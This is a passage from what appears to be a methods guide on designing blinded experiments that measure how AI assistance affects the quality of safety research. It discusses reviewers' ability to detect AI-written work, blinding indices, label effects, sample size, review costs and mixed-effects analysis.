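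Reviewers of interpretability reports could score the claims and evidence first, then read the normalised report and score it again. The first scores would be based on material with few stylistic cues, and the second would reflect the author's reasoning. This would add reviewing time, perhaps half an hour per output, and the second scores would not be independent of the first.

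## Testing whether reviewers stayed blind

Organisers can remove every cue they think of and still not know whether reviewers have worked out which outputs are AI-assisted. They can check by asking each reviewer to guess whether the author used AI (a "source guess"). If reviewers guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has at least partly failed.

### A physics panel that could usually tell

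*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, reports the reviewers' guesses and their scores. For each of eight projects, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan without AI. Students who didn't work on the topic then gave the same title, background and goal to mid-2025 ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, which produced 24 more plans. The organisers edited the human plans only lightly.

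Four faculty members or senior postdocs, all co-authors of the study, reviewed every plan. They did not know how many came from AI. For each plan, they first guessed the source and then gave scores from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources and feasibility.

The reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. The best reviewer was right 88% of the time and the worst 59%. The reviewers identified 84% of ChatGPT's plans as AI plans, 81% of DeepSeek's and 72% of Claude's.

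Reviewers suspected AI when a plan had five tidy steps, round timelines or missing citations, when it used machine-learning buzzwords, or when it tacked on a step involving a language model. They suspected a human when a plan used odd jargon or the word "we", cited the author's own work, or kept the project small enough to finish. They also suspected a human when a plan mentioned an instrument that pointed to a particular institute, which came close to identifying the author.

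Liu and colleagues gave the same task to AI reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 identified the source of all 32 plans. Their stated reasons overlapped with the human reviewers', but the models applied them consistently. They took repetitive sentence structure, a stock step on risk and a promised "public white paper" as signs of AI. They took exact parameter ranges and a cautious order of work, such as testing a method on simulations before using real data, as signs of a human. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recognised every human plan but only 67% of the AI plans. Thirty-two short plans are too few to show that frontier models can reliably detect AI text in general. Still, a reviewer might learn an output's source by pasting it into a chatbot, which is another reason to forbid doing so.

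### Higher scores from AI reviewers

The human reviewers gave AI and human plans nearly the same average score, while every AI reviewer preferred the AI plans:

| Reviewer | AI plans | Human plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| Codex 5.5 Pro, scoring before guessing | 4.51 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.24 | 3.72 |

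People and models agreed about the human plans, so almost all of their disagreement was about the AI plans. They disagreed most about clarity, where Opus and ChatGPT gave the AI plans nearly full marks and the human plans 3.75. The models did not favour their own company's work, since both Claude and ChatGPT scored ChatGPT's plans highest.

Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias. Research plans have no answer key, so the models' scores may reflect merits that the physicists missed. But GPT-4.1 showed a similar preference with the student proposals, and Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which language models rated machine-written papers above human ones. They also cite an analysis of real conference reviews in which AI-assisted reviews' apparent leniency towards AI-assisted papers disappeared after the researchers accounted for paper quality. The size of the preference therefore probably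 varies, but a study of AI assistance shouldn't use AI scores in place of human ones.

The human reviewers' average scores for the human and AI plans were equal, but the results differed greatly between projects. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects and the AI plans in the other three. The AI plans' lead was largest where the human plan was weakest, most clearly in a project on gravitational waves whose human plan scored 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead.

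Much of that correlation follows from defining the lead as the AI score minus the human score. A weak human plan increases the lead even if the AI plans are equally good in every project. Still, a few careless plans in the human arm can decide the comparison.

The averages may be equal because the plans were equally good, or because the AI plans were better but lost points when reviewers suspected their source. The reviewers guessed the source before scoring, which makes the second explanation more plausible than if they had scored first. Codex scored the plans before guessing and still preferred the AI ones, but nobody tried that order with the human reviewers.

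### The blinding index

A blinding index turns reviewers' guesses about which research was AI-assisted into a number that organisers can compare across studies. Clinical researchers developed such indices to check whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the real treatment. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) compare the three main ones in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*.

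The Bang index, which gives a separate value for each arm, is the easiest to start with. If every reviewer has to choose an answer, it is twice the share of correct guesses, minus one. Guessing at chance gives 0, always being right gives 1, and always being wrong gives −1. For the physics reviewers:

- AI plans: 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.58
- human plans: 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list 0.2 and 0.3 as rough upper limits for acceptable blinding. Both physics values are well above these limits, but the limits are conventions and don't show how harmful a given value is.

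The index for one arm can mislead on its own. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, so the index for their arm was 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received sham acupuncture also thought it was real, so the index for their arm was −0.81. Patients in both arms mostly assumed that they had received the real treatment. Reviewers may similarly assume that everybody now uses AI. They would then be right about nearly every assisted output without being able to tell the arms apart.

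In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) therefore propose subtracting one arm from the other. Here, that means taking the share of AI texts that reviewers call AI and subtracting the share of human texts that they call AI. The physics reviewers called 79% of AI plans and 28% of human plans AI, so their index is 0.51. The index for the acupuncture trial is only 0.10. When everyone has to choose, the index equals the average of the two Bang values.

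The overall share of correct guesses is a poor substitute for the simple index. The physics reviewers were right in about 77% of their judgements, but three-quarters of the plans came from AI. A reviewer who called every plan AI would have been right 75% of the time and had a simple index of 0.

These values are also imprecise because the human plans received only 32 guesses. If the guesses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.51 would run from about 0.3 to 0.65. The real uncertainty is larger because the guesses came from four people reading the same eight human plans.

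Organisers have to decide whether to allow "don't know" as an answer. Petroff and colleagues advise against it because its use depends heavily on who asks. In a heart trial, 29% of patients at one site and 72% at another said they didn't know which treatment they had received. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reply that a forced choice hides genuine uncertainty, and that people who dislike guessing may skip the question. Asking reviewers for both a choice and a confidence level avoids most of this problem, since a reviewer with no idea can pick either answer and report no confidence.

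### How well other reviewers detect AI text

The physics result may not be typical. Russell and colleagues ran five tests, including the paraphrasing tests described earlier. Across them, the majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. OpenAI's o1-pro, a reasoning model released during the study, wrote that article.

Majority votes overstate how badly blinding fails in a review panel, because each reviewer scores according to her own suspicion. Accuracy varied among the five. One caught 93% or more of the AI articles in two tests with GPT-4o or Claude text but only 17% of those by o1-pro, because of relying too much on signs of informality. Another, who had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles for AI in the test with Claude's articles. The inexperienced readers did about as well as chance but were nearly as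 confident as the experienced ones (4.0 compared with 4.4 out of 5).

Readers were much worse at detecting AI writing in a test with newer models and scientific text. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write abstracts for 15 urology studies from the text of the papers. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these 45 abstracts and the 15 published ones. They recognised 49% of the AI abstracts and 62% of the human ones.

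The urologists recognised 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-written but only 40% of Claude's. They called Claude's abstracts human about as often as they did the real human ones. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained roughly twice as many numbers as the others, which may have made them seem mechanical. Confidence did not predict accuracy, and the urologists agreed on which abstracts came from AI no more often than expected by chance.

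*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of such tests, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who read excerpts resembling German academic writing. They recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Here are the results on the same scale:

| Readers and texts | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Simple index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users of language models, articles by GPT-4o | 93% | 4% | 0.89 |
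| Physicists, research plans | 79% | 28% | 0.51 |
| Lecturers, academic excerpts | 57% | 36% | 0.21 |
| Urologists, abstracts | 49% | 38% | 0.12 |
| People who rarely or never write with language models, articles by GPT-4o | 57% | 52% | 0.05 |

The studies differ in readers, texts and models, so the table can't show which of these matters most. But organisers should not rely on the low values, because safety researchers probably resemble the readers in the top row more than those in the bottom row, and a full writeup gives them more evidence than an abstract does.

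All these comparisons are between human and AI-generated text. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, come closer to testing assisted writing. They took the introductions of 30 articles on medical simulation that predated ChatGPT and made four more versions of each with GPT-4o: a light edit, a heavy edit, a text written from a person's bullet points, and one written from the title alone. Five researchers in the field each read one version of every introduction and tried to identify which of the five kinds it was.

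Reviewers correctly judged how much AI had contributed to an introduction 19% of the time, while random guessing would give 20%. They labeled 13 of the 30 introductions written without AI as entirely AI-written, but only 3 of the 30 that were. This suggests that reviewers struggle to tell how much AI contributed to a piece of prose. However, AI may also affect the ideas and experiments in assisted research, which could give reviewers cues that an introduction lacks.

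Blinding can work tolerably well when experts judge real AI output. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate indices for a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI system or a sonographer, a specialist who performs ultrasound scans. The cardiologists often answered "don't know". When they guessed, they chose AI for 57% of the AI interpretations and 42% of the sonographers', an index of 0.14. Such interpretations probably show far less of their author's style than a research writeup does.

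### What failed blinding does to the scores

Reviewers who guess the source do no harm if it doesn't affect their scores. Suppose instead that each reviewer deducts *b* points from any text she believes is AI-made. With the physics reviewers' guesses, the average loss in each arm would be:

- AI arm: 0.79 × *b*
- human arm: 0.28 × *b*

The AI arm therefore loses (0.79 − 0.28) × *b* = 0.51*b* relative to the human arm. The multiplier is the simple blinding index, which is a good reason to report it. If *b* were half a point, the AI plans would lose about a quarter of a point, and AI would have a small real lead even though the physicists scored the two arms equally.

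The same calculation works for assisted and unassisted outputs. Suppose the assisted arm scores 6.8, the unassisted arm scores 6.0, and the index is 0.51. If reviewers deduct half a point when they suspect AI use, the assisted arm's true lead is about 1.1 points instead of 0.8. If suspected AI use impresses them and they add half a point, the true lead is about 0.5.

The formula assumes that every reviewer deducts the same amount and that the guess comes before the score. Neither will be exactly true. A reviewer who is slightly suspicious may deduct less than one who is sure, and some reviewers may deduct nothing while others deduct a lot. The result is only a rough estimate of how much the failure of blinding could matter.

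### Experiments that change only the label

Organisers can't estimate *b* by comparing the scores of outputs that reviewers called AI with those they called human, because reviewers may suspect AI when they dislike the work. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing people the same text with randomly assigned labels.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which 500 people rated advice written by a language model or by people. The advice was labelled as AI or as human regardless of its true source. Advice labelled as AI scored 3.60 for quality and advice labelled as human scored 3.91, so *b* is about 0.31 points, or 0.26 standard deviations. Although participants marked advice down when it was labelled as AI, they rated the language model's advice higher than the human advice, at 4.05 compared with 3.46.

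If the scores in a safety study had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, a penalty of 0.26 standard deviations would be about 0.4 points. With an index of 0.51, the assisted arm would lose about 0.2 points. These figures are only illustrative, because experts reading research may react differently from lay readers of advice.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none:

- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of UK adults, found that an AI label on an article made it seem less accurate but had little wider effect. It also cites two earlier experiments in which labels had no significant effect on perceived credibility or quality.
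- Todasco and Cesare, who found no reliable average effect on very short stories, did find that readers with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to recommend stories labelled as AI-written. The same attitudes made no such difference for stories labelled as human-written.
- Akpinar and colleagues told some readers which research abstracts a language model had written or edited and had others guess. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, the readers who knew rated human-written, AI-written and AI-edited abstracts all higher than the guessers did.

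An average near zero can therefore occur when some reviewers deduct points and others add them. These opposing biases harm the comparison less if each reviewer reads both arms and the panel is balanced, but a panel recruited mostly from AI enthusiasts or sceptics could still be clearly biased. When recruiting reviewers, organisers can ask about attitudes to AI among other questions so that the topic doesn't stand out.

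Most labels in these experiments named AI as the author, which probably makes *b* larger than it would be for AI assistance. Leysen and colleagues cite research in which readers discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and a study in which the label "AI-generated" hurt mainly when people took it to mean full automation. A reviewer who only suspects AI may also be more cautious about deducting points than one who sees a label and has no doubt about the source.

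Leysen and colleagues' own experiment has the best design for a safety study to copy, although all its reviewers were AI systems. They took 150 conference submissions and replaced only the statement of how the authors had used AI. When the statement disclosed help with writing, code or research, average ratings changed by between −0.07 and +0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the confidence intervals rule out average penalties larger than 0.21. When it disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, Gemini 4 Argon deducted 0.48 points if asked only for a rating and 0.32 if it first wrote a review. A safety study could have human reviewers rate papers altered in the same way.

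### Correct guesses that come from real quality

Excluding reviewers who correctly guessed whether the work was AI-assisted can badly distort the result, because the quality of the work is itself a clue to the answer.

People often assume that a human wrote the text they judge to be better. In an experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared a human text with an AI text. They found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalysed 2,300 judgements by 230 people who rated poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT, and only afterwards guessed the source of each poem. They tended to think that a human had written the poems they liked. Because they rated each poem first, suspicion about its source is less likely to explain this result than if they had guessed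 first, although a reader may still form a suspicion while reading.

Safety reviewers might instead attribute thorough work to AI. Either habit makes it misleading to exclude reviews in which the reviewer guessed the source correctly. Suppose each arm receives 100 reviews, strong outputs always score 8 and weak ones always score 4. AI helps, so 70 reviews in the assisted arm are of strong outputs, compared with 50 in the unassisted arm. No reviewer is biased for or against AI, and only quality hints at the source. Reviewers guess AI for 70% of strong outputs and 30% of weak ones, or the reverse.

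| Reviews included | Assisted | Unassisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 6.8 | 6.0 | +0.8 |
| Wrong guesses only, if reviewers credit strong work to AI | 6.0 | 6.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong guesses only, if reviewers credit strong work to people | 7.4 | 5.2 | +2.2 |

If reviewers credit strong work to AI, they guess correctly for most of the strong assisted outputs and most of the weak unassisted ones. Dropping those reviews leaves too many weak assisted outputs and too many strong unassisted ones, so a real benefit looks like a harm of the same size. This can happen even when blinding is almost perfect. In this case, reviewers guess AI for 58% of assisted outputs and 50% of unassisted ones, so the simple index is only 0.08.

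Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients in drug trials to guess their arm soon after treatment begins, before it has had time to work, so that they can't infer their arm from an improvement in health. This partial solution isn't available here, because reviewers can't guess the source before reading the work, and once they have read it, they also have an opinion of its quality. A high blinding index may mean that the organisers left cues in the text, or that AI changed the research so much that experts noticed. Organisers can't tell which from the index alone, so they also need to know why reviewers guessed as they did.

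### Planning the check

Organisers should plan the blinding check before the study begins. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that there is no established way to ask people for their guess or to analyse the answers, so it is easy to pick a method afterwards that makes the blinding look successful.

In a pilot before the main review, five judges could each guess the source of ten assisted and ten unassisted outputs, after the organisers have applied the template and normalised the style. The resulting 50 guesses per arm would be enough to estimate the simple index to within about 0.2. The pilot would clearly show a failure as bad as the physics panel's, but it couldn't distinguish perfect blinding from an index of 0.1. The same uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the Stanford team's small test, in which judges guessed at chance after style normalisation.

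Some judges should be people who use language models heavily for writing, like the best readers in Russell and colleagues' study. They should mark the passages that gave the source away and explain why, as those readers did. Organisers can make the test stricter by telling judges after each guess whether they were right, because people can learn from such feedback. If the judges keep naming the same cue, such as evenly sized steps in the template, the organisers can fix it and test again with new judges. Pilot judges should not review outputs in the main study, because they have practised looking for signs of AI.

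In the main study, reviewers should guess only after submitting all their scores. If they guessed after each output, they would start looking for cues in the next one. They can answer these questions along with the one about recognising the author:

1. Do you think the organisers allowed this author to use AI for the research? Answer yes or no, even if you have to guess.
2. How likely do you think it is, from 0% to 100%?
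3. What is your main reason? Point to a passage if you can.
4. When did you first think so: before scoring, while scoring, or only when we asked?

The first question is about the research because reviewers already know that a language model edited all the text. The percentages are useful for the bias formula because a reviewer who is 55% sure that an output was assisted may react differently from one who is 95% sure. If reviewers put the probability of assistance at an average of 60% for assisted outputs and 45% for unassisted ones, and deduct points in proportion to that probability, the assisted arm loses 0.15*b* relative to the unassisted arm.

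Someone who doesn't know which arm each paper came from should sort the reasons reviewers give for their guesses into cues from the format, the prose, the author's identity and the content. If most correct guesses rest on format or prose, the blinding was inadequate. If they rest on content, such as "this lists every standard objection", the reviewers may have noticed a real effect of AI on the research. Reviewers don't always know why they suspect something, so their reasons are helpful but not conclusive evidence.

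If ethics review allows it, organisers can estimate *b* with false labels. For a few pilot writeups, they could randomly tell each reviewer that the author did or did not use AI. Reviewers should score these writeups after the main scoring, because a label could prompt them to think about AI use in the other outputs. The organisers should explain the deception as soon as reviewing ends. They shouldn't put false labels on participants' outputs, since that could unfairly affect someone's score or bonus.

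An alternative that requires no deception is to give extra reviewers the same outputs as the main panel, with true labels showing which arm each came from. Suppose the assisted arm leads by 0.8 points among blinded reviewers, whose simple index is 0.51, and by 0.6 among informed ones. The informed reviewers apply the full deduction, *b*, to the assisted arm, while the blinded reviewers' guesses reduce its lead by 51% of *b*. The 0.2-point difference between the leads is therefore 49% of *b*, which makes *b* about 0.4 and the corrected lead about 1.0. This assumes that informed reviewers are otherwise like the blinded ones and that guessing an output's arm affects its score as much as being told.

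With twenty reviewers, either estimate of *b* will be very uncertain, so organisers should also report how the main result would change across a range of plausible values, chosen before they see the scores. They can also report the value of *b* that would reduce the result to zero. A lead of 0.8 points with an index of 0.51 would disappear only if reviewers added about 1.6 points to every output they believed was AI-assisted, which is several times the label effect in the advice experiment. With an index of 0.1, they would have to add 8 points, almost the entire scale.

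## Sample size, cost and analysis

A reviewer's score depends on the writeup's quality, but also on how strict she is and how she reacts to the particular argument. A study has to be large enough to distinguish the effect of AI from this variation, and adding reviews alone is not enough. Fifty reviews of one assisted writeup and fifty of one unassisted writeup would show precisely which document experts prefer, but almost nothing about the effect of AI, because the better document may have the better author.

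### Sources of variation

For overall scores in the ideation study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* estimates a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.26 between ideas and 1.07 between reviewers. This means that ideas typically differed from the average idea by about half a point (the square root of 0.26), and reviewers differed in strictness by about a full point. The remaining variation comes from the interaction between reviewer and idea, as when a reviewer dislikes one approach, and from reviewers' inconsistency. Organisers could separate these two only by having reviewers score the same output twice without remembering their first score.

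This small variation between ideas helps explain why the Stanford reviewers agreed on the best and worst ideas only 56% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

Conference reviewers agreed more often, but their decisions still depend heavily on chance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment described earlier, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and a smaller experiment in 2014 found almost the same. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) notes that committees choosing at random would have agreed on only 23.5% of accepted papers, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 of the 2021 papers even though each committee was unanimous. Agreement among a few reviewers is therefore weak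 evidence of what other experts would think.

### Reviews, outputs and reviewers as data points

In the execution study, Si and colleagues compared the human and AI ideas twice, first treating each of the 181 reviews as a data point, then each of the 43 ideas. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

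| Criterion | Human lead, 181 reviews | p | Human lead, 43 ideas | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Excitement | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

When each review counted as one data point, human ideas scored significantly higher on the last three criteria and on soundness. When each idea counted as one data point, none of the differences was significant, although their sizes hardly changed. The first analysis used one-sided tests, which halve the p-value when the difference goes in the expected direction, and the second used two-sided tests. The choice of test is not the main reason the results disagree, because doubling the first analysis's p-value of 0.01 or halving the second's 0.18 would not move either across the significance threshold.

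The analysis by idea is the more trustworthy of the two. All four or five reviews of a project reflect the same flaws and merits, so the fifth review adds less information than a first review of another project would. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces this mistake to what the ecologist Hurlbert called pseudoreplication. It also gives a formula for the damage, known as the design effect:

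design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the average number of reviews per output, and *ρ* is the correlation between two reviews of the same output. If *ρ* is 0.13, the value implied by the variances assumed below, the design effect is about 1.4 and the 181 reviews carry as much information as 127 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes. If reviews of the same output were perfectly correlated, each output would count as one observation, and if they were uncorrelated, no adjustment would be needed.

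Reviewers cause a similar problem, since a harsh reviewer lowers the score of everything she reads. The ideation study therefore includes a third analysis, which subtracts each reviewer's average score for human ideas from her average for AI ideas. The table compares the three analyses, and a fourth that combines them, for the overall score of the hand-picked AI ideas.

| What counts as a data point | Lead over human ideas | p |
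|---|---|---|
| Each review | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Each idea | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Each reviewer | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Mixed-effects model | 0.61 | 0.056 |

Someone who chose an analysis after seeing these results could report either a significant lead or none. The analysis by reviewer gives the smallest p-value, but it treats reviewers as independent even when they read the same ideas. It therefore supports a claim about how other reviewers would score these ideas, but not about how new ideas from the same sources would score. The AI ideas' lead on novelty is more robust because it was significant in all four analyses.

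Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how results change when an analysis ignores that the same people rate many items. They simulated comparisons of two AI models, using data from 123 people who had each rated 350 conversations for safety. At 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. On a second dataset, accounting for who gave each rating increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on some measures.

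### How many outputs a study needs

Suppose each arm has *n* outputs with *k* reviews each. Let *V* be the variance between outputs in the same arm, *W* the variance between reviews of one output, and *d* the smallest difference the organisers want to detect. An output's average score then has a variance of *V* + *W*/*k*. For an 80% chance of detecting *d* (80% "power") with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the study needs about

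*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*V* + *W*/*k*) / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

No study has measured these variances for safety writeups, so the calculation assumes *V* = 0.45 and *W* = 2.9. Their sum, 3.35, is close to the variance of single overall scores in the ideation study, which ranged from 2.9 to 3.6 across the three arms. The split between them is less certain. The Stanford model's estimates of the variance between ideas range from 0.20 to 0.50 across criteria, so 0.45 is near the top. But writeups that took two days may differ more in quality than ideas that took an afternoon.

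With these values, detecting a half-point difference takes about 104 outputs per arm with 2.4 reviews each (roughly the ideation study's average), 65 with 5, or 47 with 10. Extra reviews reduce only the *W*/*k* part, so the study would need 29 outputs per arm even with unlimited reviews. *Power contours* (2019) notes the same limit in psychology, where adding participants can't make up for too few test items. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) describes a word-production experiment in which power stayed below 60% with 20 items, even with 96 participants.

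The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change in assumptions | Outputs per arm, 5 reviews each | 10 reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 47 |
| Detect 0.8 points instead of 0.5 | 26 | 19 |
| Detect 0.25 points | 259 | 186 |
| Double the variance between outputs | 93 | 75 |
| Halve the variance between reviews | 47 | 38 |
| 90% power instead of 80% | 87 | 63 |
| Significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 | 110 | 79 |

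Detecting a difference half as large requires a study four times the size, so organisers should first decide how large a difference would matter to them. They can also use the formula to find the smallest difference that a study of a given size could reliably detect. A study with 20 outputs per arm and five reviews of each has 80% power only for differences of about 0.9 points or more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports make clear what a study did and did not have the power to show.

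The balanced assignment described earlier reduces these numbers because each reviewer's strictness cancels out of the comparison. Subtracting the variance between reviewers (about 1.1) from *W* leaves about 1.8, which lowers the requirement with five reviews per output from 65 outputs per arm to 51. If each researcher also works in both arms, differences in general skill cancel out too. If skill accounts for half of the variance between outputs, 37 researchers writing two outputs each would be enough. The figure of one half is a guess and should be checked in a pilot.

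Si and colleagues gained statistical power in another way, by subtracting each idea's score before execution from its score afterwards. Overall scores fell by 1.35 points more for AI ideas than for human ideas, a highly significant difference. Si and colleagues say the subtraction removed differences in quality between ideas, but it can't have removed much, because overall scores before and after execution were almost uncorrelated (−0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas). The result was clear mainly because the subtraction added the AI ideas' lead of 0.79 points before execution to their deficit of 0.56 points afterwards.

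A safety study could have reviewers rate a short unaided writeup from each researcher before the study, then adjust for that rating in the analysis. The adjustment would remove 36% of the variance in researchers' later scores if the rating had a correlation of 0.6 with those scores, but only about 2% if the correlation were 0.15.

### Hours and money

In the Stanford studies, reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on an idea, for a fee of $25, and 52 minutes on a finished project, for $50. Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers $150 an hour. The table applies these figures to the conceptual task described earlier, which takes each researcher 16 hours. It covers both arms and assumes the study aims to detect a half-point difference.

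| | 2.4 reviews each | 5 reviews each | 10 reviews each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 208 | 130 | 94 |
| Hours of research and writing | 3,328 | 2,080 | 1,504 |
| Researchers' pay | $499,200 | $312,000 | $225,600 |
| Reviews | 499 | 650 | 940 |
| Hours of reviewing (32 or 52 minutes each) | 270 or 430 | 350 or 560 | 500 or 810 |
| Review fees ($25 or $50 each) | $12,500 or $25,000 | $16,250 or $32,500 | $23,500 or $47,000 |
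| Total with $50 fees | $524,200 | $344,500 | $272,600 |

Ten reviews per output is the cheapest of these options because an output costs $2,400 and a review only $50. Fees that low may not attract senior safety researchers. At $150 an hour, a 52-minute review costs $130, which raises the total for ten reviews each to about $348,000, still less than the $396,500 for five. The cheapest number of reviews per output is approximately

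*k* = √( (*W*/*V*) × (cost of an output / cost of a review) )

This gives about 18 reviews at a fee of $50 per review, 11 at $130, and four at $1,000, which is within the range the Alignment Journal plans to pay.

Studies that compare AI models often recommend spreading ratings over more documents instead of rating each one several times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), for example, concludes that rating documents once is better than rating half as many twice. That calculation holds the number of ratings fixed and leaves out the cost of the documents, which are the main expense in a safety study.

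Qualified reviewers may be harder to find than funding. If each reviewer reads eight outputs, 940 reviews require 118 reviewers, while the Stanford studies recruited 79 and 58 from a much larger field. A more realistic study might aim to detect a difference of 0.8 points, with 26 outputs per arm and five reviews of each output. It would need 33 reviewers and cost about $138,000 with $50 fees, but would have only about a 43% chance of detecting a true benefit of half a point.

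Interpretability reports cost more, at $3,600 per output for 24 hours of work, before computing costs. AI use adds little by comparison. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, so running one throughout the 16-hour task would add $64 to the cost of an assisted output. These totals also exclude the organisers' time for recruitment, style normalisation and checking, which could be considerable.

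### A model for the scores

A mixed-effects model handles outputs and reviewers together. It treats the score that reviewer *j* gives output *i* as a sum:

*S*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *a*·*x*ᵢ + *o*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ·*x*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

- *m* is the average score of unassisted outputs.
- *x*ᵢ is 1 for an assisted output and 0 for an unassisted one, so *a* is the effect the study wants to estimate.
- *o*ᵢ is how much better or worse this output is than the average for its arm.
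- *r*ⱼ is how generous or strict this reviewer is.
- *p*ⱼ is how much more or less than the average reviewer she favours assisted outputs.
- *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else, including her reaction to this particular output.

For example, take *m* = 6.0 and *a* = 0.8. A fairly good assisted output (+0.5) goes to a strict reviewer (−1.0) who slightly favours assisted work (+0.2) but dislikes the output's argument (−0.5). The score is 6.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 6.0.

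The model treats the values of *o*, *r* and *p* as random draws instead of working out each one exactly. It estimates how widely they vary and uses this to calculate the uncertainty in *a*. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that both people and materials need random effects because the experimenter could have chosen others and wants the conclusion to hold for those too. If researchers work in both arms, the model also needs a term for each researcher and one for each research question.

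The *p* term matters when there are few reviewers, because balanced assignment cancels a reviewer's strictness but not her preference for assisted work. If two of a study's six reviewers strongly prefer assisted work, adding outputs won't correct for that preference.

Organisers can check the sample size by simulating a thousand datasets with plausible variances and counting how often the model detects the effect. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives a formula for some models of this kind. In its simulations, studies designed for 90% power achieved 88% to 90%.

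Small studies also need a safeguard against the usual approximations, which can make results look too certain. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that one common method needs about 50 clusters (here, outputs or reviewers), and estimates that with 11 to 20 clusters a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. A randomisation test avoids these approximations. Suppose 12 researchers each answered two questions, and a coin toss decided which one each researcher answered with AI. There were 2¹² = 4,096 possible assignments. The analyst keeps the scores fixed, recalculates the difference between the arms for each assignment, and counts how many are at least as large as the observed difference. If there are 80, the p-value is 80/4,096, or about 0.02.

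### A model for pairwise choices

When reviewers choose between two outputs, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a strength *q*, and the probability that a reviewer prefers output 1 to output 2 is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*q*₁ − *q*₂))

Two outputs of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A strength difference of 0.4 gives the stronger output a 60% chance, and a difference of 1.1 gives it 75%. The analyst models each output's strength as its own deviation plus, if it was AI-assisted, a bonus shared by all assisted outputs. This bonus measures the effect of AI and is the main result. An output gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one, whereas the tournament in the ideation study gave one point for any win.

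Choices by the same reviewer or about the same output are not independent, so this model needs random effects too. Even if all choices were independent, distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split with 80% power would take about 194 choices. The best balance between more outputs and more reviews per output can also differ from the one for scores. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) shows in simulations of AI model comparisons that counts of wins benefited more from extra items, while average errors benefited more from extra ratings per item.

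### Missing outputs and rule-breaking

Keeping everyone in their assigned arm, as recommended earlier, is harder when some researchers submit nothing, like the third of recruits who dropped out of the execution study. Reviewers can't score missing papers, but organisers can estimate how much those papers might affect the results.

Suppose each arm has 20 researchers. All 20 assisted researchers finish, with an average score of 6.8, and 18 unassisted researchers finish, with an average of 6.3, so AI appears to add 0.5 points. If the two missing outputs had each scored 1, the unassisted average would be 5.8 and the difference would be 1.0. If they had each scored 10, the difference would be only 0.1. These extremes are unlikely, but reporting them shows how much two dropouts could change the result.

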